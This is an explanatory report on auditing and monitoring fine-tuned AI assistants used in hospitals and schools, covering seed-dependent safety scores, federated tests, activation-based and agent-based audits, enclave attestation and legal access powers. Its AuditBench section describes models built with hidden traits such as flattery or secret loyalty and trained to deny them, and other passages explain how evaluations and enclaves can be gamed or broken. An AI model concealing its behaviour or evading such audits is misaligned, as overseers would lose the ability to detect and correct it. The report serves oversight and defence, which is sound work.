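Even with a suitable test, a fine-tuned model's safety score can change for trivial reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on two harmless sets of general instructions. They repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then gave each model 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

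Fine-tuning on either dataset made both models less safe, but how much depended on the random seed. After four passes over one dataset, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Scores also varied across five tests of the same model, and varied more after fine-tuning. When asked twice to write something cruel about Asian students, one model responded with a reprimand the first time and the abuse the second time. Making word choice more random raised the average harm of Llama's responses but made no visible difference to Mistral's.

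If a regulator had set the limit at 78%, the same data and recipe would have produced one model that passed and one that failed. A hospital could exploit this without doing anything that looks dishonest. If each training run has a 30% chance of passing, a hospital that trains five versions has an 83% chance of producing at least one that passes.

A better rule would apply to the exact weights the hospital intends to use. The overseer would test them several times at the hospital's own settings, require even the worst end of the range of results to meet the limit, and ask how many other versions the hospital had tried. The overseer would test again after every retraining, even if the data had not changed.

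A commercial provider's safeguards can interfere with testing. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, and the model became safer, probably because OpenAI applies its own safeguards. Partway through, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test questions, and they had to drop ten questions. An auditor who plans to send thousands of unsafe requests should get the provider's permission first.

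### Sending the test to the records

Federated evaluation tests a model on an institution's own cases without moving them. The standard example is MedPerf, an open platform whose workings *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) outlines. For the message assistant, the process would look like this:

1. The organizer defines the benchmark and packs its software into containers, which run the same way on any computer. One container converts each hospital's messages to a common format and another scores the answers. The benchmark also includes reference models for comparison.
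2. An administrator approves the benchmark, and each hospital decides whether to take part.
3. Each hospital selects and prepares its cases, and its clinicians label them.
4. The hospital downloads the assistant and runs it on those cases, on computers with no outside connection.
5. The scoring container calculates the results. Staff check that they contain no text from patients and send only the scores to the organizer.

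MedPerf's best-known uses involve medical images, and it appears that no one has published a case of using it to test a language model that writes to patients. Such tests are needed: Seegmiller and colleagues, for example, did not run commercial models on their real test cases. Even with federated evaluation, the provider of a commercial model would have to let its weights into the hospital, or the hospital would need an agreement allowing it to send the messages out. An open-weight model with an adapter avoids both problems.

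Labeling is harder for messages than for images. Two good replies can have almost no words in common, so clinicians would have to write down what each reply must do, such as send the patient to urgent care and flag the message for a nurse. The hospitals have to agree on these requirements, or their scores will measure different things. If one hospital requires contingency plans and another doesn't, the same assistant will score lower at the stricter hospital.

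A judge model inside the container can then compare each draft with the list. Its mistakes matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant misses the danger in 10 of 1,000 messages. A judge that catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 2% of good drafts would report 9 real failures and about 20 false ones, making the failure rate look nearly three times as high as it is. Clinicians should read every flagged draft, along with a random sample of the rest to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

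A hospital that wanted a good score could leave out difficult messages, train the assistant on the test cases or alter the results. To make this harder, the organizer can have each hospital register a cryptographic fingerprint of its cases before the assistant arrives, and have the scoring container sign its results, so that later changes to either can be detected. If a weak reference model scores 95% at one hospital and 60% at the others, that hospital's cases are probably too easy or its labels are wrong. None of these checks proves that the hospital chose its cases fairly. A published rule for drawing them at random would help, but only an inspector with access to the records could confirm that the hospital followed it.

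Scores can also reveal something about patients. If the farming hospital reports a score for pesticide messages from women over 70, and only one such woman wrote, the score reveals that she did. Hospitals often withhold figures for groups of fewer than about ten people, but that could hide the whole pesticide result. Combining counts from all three hospitals would barely help, because the other two have almost no such messages. Differential privacy adds random noise to the counts, so two failures among 20 messages might be reported as one or four. Readers could tell that a problem may exist, but not how common it is.

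### Reading the traces of fine-tuning

An overseer who has the weights can look for what the model learned without any test cases. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on one narrow subject changes a model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. They ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 random texts, mostly from the web, and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

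$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\Big(h^{\text{tuned}}_j(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_j(x_i)\Big)$$

Here $h_j(x_i)$ is the activation in a middle layer at token $j$ of text $x_i$. One technique translates the difference into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". Another technique scales up the difference and adds it to the activations while the model writes. When the same model was altered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

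Minder and colleagues then gave these clues to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send up to five prompts to both models. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, some of them trained on bad medical advice. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Finer details were harder to identify. The agent with the clues earned at least four of five points for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

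The method works because all the training examples have something in common, which the model learns to expect everywhere. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the training's broad aim. More realistic training on a single field left a fainter trace, and the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or none.

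The three hospitals' assistant would probably fall into this last group. Its training messages cover hundreds of complaints, but all come from patients writing to their doctors. An overseer might learn from the weights that the hospitals had trained it on patients' messages, which the hospitals would have disclosed anyway. The method seems unlikely to reveal the absence of contingency plans, because that absence is not a subject.

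The altered models wrote text that closely resembled their training data, so a technique that helps the overseer could also help someone learn what patients wrote. A hospital would have good reason to allow such an examination only on its own premises, or only of an adapter trained with differential privacy.

### Agents that look for hidden behavior

Knowing what a model was trained on isn't enough to establish how it behaves. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench* to measure how well automated auditors find bad behavior they haven't been told about. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden traits, such as flattery, inventing citations or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their traits when asked.

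The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Results depended on the tool it had in addition to ordinary chat:

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of test conversations run by another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Pushing the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Many generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
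| Having the model write the user's next message, from many starting points | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools use a second model to produce many different prompts, and they don't require the weights of the model being tested. Tools that read or change activations helped much less, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models where they did best.

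Minder and colleagues got their best results from activations, but their study is compatible with AuditBench if activations mainly reveal narrow training. Half of the AuditBench models learned their trait from 3,000 sample conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, about the proportion at which the traces faded in the other experiments. The studies also used different tools, since none of the activation tools in AuditBench subtracts the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's.

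The tools' success depended heavily on how the model had learned its trait. When it had read documents describing the trait, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. When it had learned from sample conversations, the tools helped only modestly, and most of that improvement disappeared if the model had also received the stronger training against confessing. Hospitals and schools train on sample conversations, so their situation is closer to the harder case, though they have no reason to teach a model to conceal anything.

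A success rate of 58% also makes the auditor look better than it is, because an overseer would receive ten suspicions and have to find out which one was right. If all ten were wrong, the overseer would have no way to know that a trait remained. Combining tools could help, because the better tool depended on the trait. Using chat alone, the auditor found excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 attempts and excessive deference to users in 17. With the summaries of test conversations, it found the concern for animals in 37 attempts and the deference in 41.

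*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, in which an auditor trains a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. This can reveal a hidden behavior even if the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. So far the method has worked in controlled settings, and nobody has compared it with other ways of auditing. The auditor also needs permission to train the hospital's model further.

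### What a test without failures proves

Suppose the assistant makes no mistakes on 300 test messages. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

When a test finds no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible is roughly three divided by the number of trials. An assistant that completes 300 trials without a failure could therefore still fail in about 1% of cases, or 1,000 times in 100,000 conversations. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an overseer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

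This calculation applies only to conversations like those in the test. OpenAI warns that the error rates from its hardest safety tests don't represent average use, because it built the tests from cases its models had handled badly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

The trials must also be independent. If the 300 messages are really 30 messages in ten wordings each, the assistant will tend to get all ten right or all ten wrong. With $m$ wordings per message and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, $n$ trials are worth about

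$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are worth 55, and the plausible failure rate rises to about 5%.

Random sampling is a poor way to test for rare dangers. If one message in 500 mentions a symptom like the numb arm in passing, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing none. A better test would search the records for 300 such messages and try the assistant on those. If it passed them all, it could still miss up to 1% of such messages in use. But 100,000 conversations would contain only about 200 of them, so it would probably miss no more than two.

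Few institutions have 300 examples of a rare danger, but pooling results can help. If each of the three hospitals runs 300 trials without a failure, the combined 900 trials lower the highest plausible failure rate from 1% to 0.33%. The lower figure is for an equal mix of the three hospitals' messages, and it applies to each hospital only if the assistant fails equally often at all of them.

Suppose instead that the assistant never fails at the two larger hospitals but fails on 0.8% of the farming hospital's messages. It would still have a 9% chance of passing all 900 trials. The average failure rate across the hospitals, 0.27%, would be within the pooled limit, but the farming hospital's rate would be more than twice that limit. The farming hospital can conclude from its own 300 trials only that its rate is probably below 1%.

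Sampling in proportion to the number of messages would be worse for the farming hospital. It holds 2,000 of the 122,000 messages, so it would contribute only 15 of the 900 trials. Even if the model passed all 15, its failure rate there could plausibly be as high as 18%.

If failures do occur, the hospitals can check whether their failure rates differ too much to combine. With 2, 3 and 13 failures in 300 trials each, the pooled rate is 2%. If all three hospitals had the same underlying rate, differences this large would arise only about once in 500 tests. The organizer should then report each hospital's rate and find out what went wrong at the third. The pooled rate would be a poor forecast for a fourth hospital considering joining, since three sites give little information about how much hospitals vary.

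### Which failures each kind of test can find

The tests complement one another because their results depend on different things. Public questions cover only what their writers thought of, local tests cover only what the hospital's clinicians labeled, and what an examination of the weights reveals depends on how narrow the training was.

| Failure | Public questions | Tests on local records | Examining the weights |
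|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests that the base model refused | Usually find it | Find it only if someone adds such requests | May suggest a cause, but asking is easier |
| Bad advice spreads to unrelated subjects | Find it if they cover other subjects | Unlikely, since the cases are all medical | Often, if the training was narrow |
| Misses a numb arm in a refill request | Only with similar questions | Find it with enough labeled cases | Unlikely |
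| Handles pesticide messages badly | Unlikely | Find it at the farming hospital, if it has enough cases | Unlikely |
| Misbehaves only after a particular trigger | Only by luck | Only if the trigger occurs in the cases | Sometimes |
| Leaves out contingency plans | Find it if the criteria reward them | Find it only if the clinicians want them | Unlikely |

Local tests are the best way to find most of the failures that would worry the three hospitals, but they reflect the hospitals' habits. If clinicians at all three see nothing wrong with leaving out a contingency plan, they will label replies without one as good, and the assistant will pass. HealthBench's criteria come from physicians elsewhere. They cover whether an answer tells people when to seek care, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, so this public test could catch an omission that every local reviewer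 had accepted.

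## Can training, inspection and monitoring take place where the data are?

Overseers who are not allowed to take records away can sometimes examine them in a secure processing environment. Approved people log in to this controlled workspace, bring in their software and models, and analyze records they cannot download. If the three hospitals put their messages in such an environment, an auditor with permission could read the training replies, count the contingency plans and try the assistant on real cases.

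England already runs several such environments for health records. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) used one to test a language model on the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The environment held data on 2,125,549 adults, but only as codes for things such as diagnoses and drugs, with no free text, so nobody could have tested a message assistant there. The researchers also had access for only five months, which is long enough for a test but too short to monitor a model that changes every quarter.

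### The Foresight case

Training a model inside such an environment has been more controversial. Foresight is a model that predicts what will happen next in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, on de-identified records of about 57 million people. It works like a language model, but its vocabulary is about 40,000 codes for medical events instead of pieces of words.

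Ball's *Observer* article *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (2025) described Foresight as using Meta's Llama 2. The team's slides, *Foresight* (Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson, 2025), describe a model with the Llama architecture and 243 million weights that started from random values, so it used Meta's design but none of Meta's trained weights. Training took four days on eight graphics cards.

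NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* says that the records and the trained model both stay in the environment. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power but could see neither. NHS England told Digital Health News that results may leave only after a member of NHS staff has checked that they could not be used to identify a patient (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025).

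King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) announced the project on May 7, 2025, with praise from two cabinet ministers. On May 29, a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (GPs) asked NHS England to pause it and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The two bodies told Pulse they had not known that anyone was using GP data, collected for Covid-19 research, to train an AI model (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). NHS England paused the project during a review by its data protection officer. It had already told the researchers that they could not start new projects under the same data agreement, according to the June 5 minutes of its advisory group, *Advisory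 Group for Data (AGD)* (2025).

Foresight's register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, dates its approval to December 22, 2023. In *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, Baroness Merron (2025), a health minister, explained that a board had to approve each project and that the NHS representative on it had to agree. She also listed ten reviews of the underlying data agreement by NHS advisory bodies, all between June 2020 and November 2022, at least a year before the board approved Foresight. The group that represents GPs had last reviewed the agreement in July 2021. NHS England could therefore truthfully say that GPs' representatives had reviewed the agreement, even though nobody had told the GPs about the model.

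The campaign group medConfidential argued in a complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), that the records were still personal data because the environment replaces names and NHS numbers with codes but leaves the dates of medical events unchanged. A woman who has given birth three times is almost certainly the only person in the data with those three dates, and anyone who recognizes them can read the rest of her history. The complaint also pointed out that the national opt-out had not applied. The pandemic had justified ignoring it for Covid-19 research, but that justification does not cover Foresight if Foresight was not Covid-19 research. In June 2025, NHS England sent the research program's other pending projects to its advisory group, which did not support most of them, according to medConfidential.

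Foresight still appears to be on hold. NHS England's project page, last edited on July 14, 2025, describes it as "currently paused". The researchers released a preprint in August 2026. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the preprint contains no results from the environment because the team had not asked for any to be checked before the pause. The post also says that nobody has resubmitted the project for approval and that the internal review seems to be unpublished. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), an entry in its disclosure log, shows that the regulator withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on whether the training was lawful.

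Nobody has reported a leak from Foresight, so the containment may have worked as intended. The GPs objected because they had handed over records for one use and learned of another from news coverage, and tighter security could not have resolved that. The three hospitals would face the same issue even if their messages never left a single locked server. Their agreement would have to name model training as a purpose, and someone who represents the patients and clinicians would have to review the project itself as well as the agreement that covers it.

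### Why a model is harder to clear than a table

Staff who check outputs mostly deal with tables and statistics, for which they have workable rules. Suppose a researcher wants to take out the number of patients treated for pesticide exposure:

| Age | Patients | Rounded to the nearest 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 31 | 30 |
| 40 to 69 | 14 | 15 |
| 70 and over | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 45 |

A common rule is to hide counts below ten. If the checker hides only the 2, a reader can recover it by subtracting 31 and 14 from 47, so the checker has to hide a second number or round them all. This is fiddly work, but a trained person can look at the table and see what a reader could work out from it.

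A checker can't learn about individual patients by reading Foresight's 243 million weights, because no weight belongs to a particular patient. The model has only about four weights per person, and the average person contributed around 140 events, so it can't have stored most histories in full. But that average offers little reassurance to a patient with an unusual history, because a model can memorize some records and not others.

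The checker can only attack the model and see what comes out, and a failed attack doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed. A dishonest researcher could also hide records in the last digits of the weights, where they would barely affect the predictions. Differential privacy during training would give the checker stronger assurance, provided the checker could confirm the settings. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, called generative health models that protect privacy an "open, unsolved scientific problem" and wanted such models kept under NHS control. From 2029, anyone who wants to take a model out of the European Health Data Space's environments will face the same problem.

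medConfidential proposes leaving the model inside for good. Researchers would test it there and take out only what they had learned, for example that a certain drug helps a certain group of patients. This makes sense for a research model like Foresight, and it has the advantage that other people can challenge a written finding. It doesn't work for the message assistant, whose whole purpose is to draft replies at a clinic. The hospitals could keep the model in the environment and let clinics send messages to it, but then every draft would be an output. A person can't check each one for traces of other patients before the clinician sees it, at least not without taking longer than it would to write the reply.

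### Proving what ran on a locked machine

Outsiders have to take NHS England's word that its industry partners never saw the data. Confidential computing can partly replace such assurances with evidence. It relies on an enclave, a region of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the computer's owner and operating system can't read it. Recent server processors from Intel and AMD can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and some of Nvidia's graphics processors can too, which makes the method practical for language models.

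Suppose the provider wants to keep its weights secret, the teaching hospital wants to keep its messages secret, and an auditor wants to know that one was trained on the other:

1. The parties agree on a training program. Each computes its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The program starts in an enclave. The processor computes the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This step is called remote attestation.
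3. The hospital and the provider each check the signature and the fingerprint. Only then do they send the enclave the keys to the encrypted messages and the encrypted weights.
4. The program trains the adapter and signs a certificate with four fingerprints: those of the base model, the messages, the program and the finished adapter.

Without seeing the messages or the weights, the auditor can confirm that a given adapter came from a given model and file of messages. To test the adapter, the auditor encrypts its questions and sends them to an enclave that holds the adapter, and only the signed scores come out. The hospital can't train on questions it has never seen, and the auditor can match the adapter's fingerprint to the one on the training certificate. That would close a gap in federated evaluation, where a hospital could submit one model for testing and use another.

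The enclave could also restore some of the ability to inspect data. An auditor might write a short program that counts the contingency plans in the training replies. If the hospital approved the program, the enclave would run it on the same file and sign the count. With an ordinary federation, the auditor would have to trust the hospital's count.

A fingerprint identifies a file but doesn't show that its contents are complete or accurate. If the hospital removed 200 complaints before encrypting its messages, the certificate would still be valid. An enclave also doesn't stop the adapter from memorizing patients' words. And somebody has to read the agreed program closely, because a flaw could cause it to send out the messages along with the scores.

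In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype of the testing half of the procedure and ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1 inside enclaves. There appears to be no published case of a hospital using the full procedure for an assistant that writes to patients.

The hardware has known weaknesses. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that a device costing less than $1,000, fitted between a server's memory and its processor, could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD enclaves. With a stolen attestation key, an attacker can forge the signature in step 2 and pass off any program as the agreed one. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against physical tampering.

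If the server is in the hospital's own basement, the hospital controls it, and the hospital is the party the auditor wants to check. Running the server in another company's data center would give the auditor better evidence, but the messages would then leave the building, though only in encrypted form. HHS treats a cloud company that stores encrypted patient records as a business associate even if it has no key, so the hospital would still need a contract with that company.

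### Watching the model in use

The steps described so far take place before patients and pupils use the model. After that, oversight depends on logs. Some providers agree not to keep any, which institutions often request for privacy, and an open-weight model running on a hospital's own computers sends the provider nothing. In both cases, only the institution can notice that a tutor has started giving away answers or that a member of staff is using the assistant for something else.

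The simplest form of monitoring is for a nurse to read a random sample of the drafts. Suppose the three hospitals together produce 1,000 drafts a day, one of which misses a danger. Reading 50 drafts a day at two minutes each takes an hour and 40 minutes, and the sample will include that day's bad draft about once every 20 working days.

The hospital can monitor the assistant much better by using information the provider never has. It can look up every patient who came to the emergency department within three days of sending a message the assistant had not flagged, and have a nurse read those messages first. It can also compare each draft with the reply the clinician sent. If clinicians keep adding the same sentence, the assistant is leaving something out. A drop in the number of edits is harder to interpret, because the drafts may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading them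 carefully.

The district has no equivalent of the emergency department. Its counselor sees every alert the tutor sends, including false ones, but not the chats that should have triggered an alert and didn't. A second model could read all the chats each night and send the counselor the most worrying ones that had not triggered an alert. This would mean more reading of pupils' private words, so the district should tell families in advance.

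None of this helps an outside overseer who may not read the logs. Private summaries are meant to give such overseers some information about what the logs contain. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described one system in *Clio* (2024). A model writes a short description of each conversation, software groups similar descriptions, and a model instructed to leave out private details gives each group a title and a summary. Clio drops groups that come from too few users, and another model checks what remains. Anthropic ran it on a million conversations and used it to find, among other things, a network of accounts producing spam, whose conversations looked alarming only when viewed together.

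Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, which they don't always do. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Google researchers, replaces this dependence with a guarantee. Its system groups conversations with a differentially private method and adds noise when it chooses keywords for each group. The model that writes the summary receives only the keywords, so it has no private details to repeat.

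Clio and Urania are both built to describe what many people do. If three pupils in a district of 10,000 write about self-harm in Spanish, Clio would probably drop the group for being too small, and Urania's noise would hide it. The summaries also describe topics, so readers can learn little from them about whether the model did its job. "Patients ask for refills and mention other symptoms" would be an accurate summary of a month in which the assistant missed every mention of a numb arm.

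A hospital could get more from the method by asking specific questions about each conversation. A local model could check whether each draft contains a contingency plan and whether the patient mentioned a new symptom, and the hospital could then publish noisy counts. With 20,000 drafts a month, noise that shifts a count by one or two wouldn't stop an overseer from soon noticing that an update had made contingency plans less common. The local model's mistakes would matter much more than the noise, so clinicians would have to check a sample of its answers. But when a single case is dangerous, somebody inside the hospital has to open the record, read it in full and call the patient.

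### Who can demand to see?

Some overseers don't need the institution's permission. Under the EU's AI Act, systems classed as high-risk must log events automatically, and both the provider and the organization using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months could be too short if a missed symptom turns out a year later to have been cancer. The logs must also record events, but not necessarily the full text of every conversation.

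Under the Act, national authorities can demand access to the data used to train and test a high-risk system, remotely if necessary, a power that no partner hospital or private auditor has. They can also ask for the source code if documents and tests are not enough to judge whether the system complies. A European regulator could therefore read the training replies and count the contingency plans itself. A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system can legally become its provider, and would then have to answer such a demand.

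The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, including many medical devices. The listed uses include emergency triage of patients and evaluating pupils' learning, even if only to steer what they learn next. An AI tutor that adapts its lessons to each pupil's results could therefore be covered, but a message assistant that only drafts replies might not be, unless it counts as a medical device. Under separate powers, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them since August 2, 2026, but evaluating a base model reveals little about what a hospital's adapter has changed.

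In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for each significant change, which would be unworkable for a model retrained on new messages every few months. Instead, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without another submission. A plan for the message assistant might allow retraining every quarter as long as the new version still flags the same 300 dangerous messages. The manufacturer must state in the plan whether changes will differ from site to site, so the plan could cover local adapters.

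Much of this may not apply to the three hospitals. US law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely on it. A tool that drafts replies for a doctor to edit has a fair claim to the exemption, and a stronger one than a tool that decides by itself which messages are urgent. No federal agency approves homework tutors or changes to them. The FTC can demand records when it investigates a vendor, but it usually does so after something has gone wrong. A district that wants regular access to logs has to write that into its contract.

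### Are there enough people to do this?

All these arrangements need somebody on site who can read an alarming draft, rerun a test or answer an inspector's questions. The AI Act will require organizations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it provides no funding for these staff.

Hospitals in England may struggle to staff this work. Digital Health News' *NHSE drops plans to publish a dedicated digital workforce plan* reported that 86% of hospital trust leaders in a 2025 NHS Providers survey expected to cut posts in non-clinical teams, including digital ones. Individual trusts decide which AI tools to adopt, according to health minister Ahmed (2026), in *Accident and Emergency Departments*, so these same teams would have to check them. When a member of Parliament asked what it would cost to monitor the NHS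 App continuously, including its AI triage, Ahmed (2026), in *NHS*, replied that planning was still under way and that the government had made no estimate.

The teaching hospital could probably manage. Checking the daily sample takes about a fifth of one nurse's time, and following up emergency visits might take another fifth. The hospital would also need an engineer to maintain the test set and logs. A community hospital with 20,000 past messages has less to monitor but needs the same skills. The farming hospital is the least likely to have those skills, even though its pesticide cases most need local review.

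Sharing staff would help more than any of the technology. The three hospitals could hire one reviewer as a business associate of each, with separate access to each set of logs. The reviewer could also compare the three sets. A state or regional education service could likewise hire one reviewer for several districts. But a reviewer paid by the hospitals is not independent of them, so an outside regulator or auditor would need the right to check some of the same cases.
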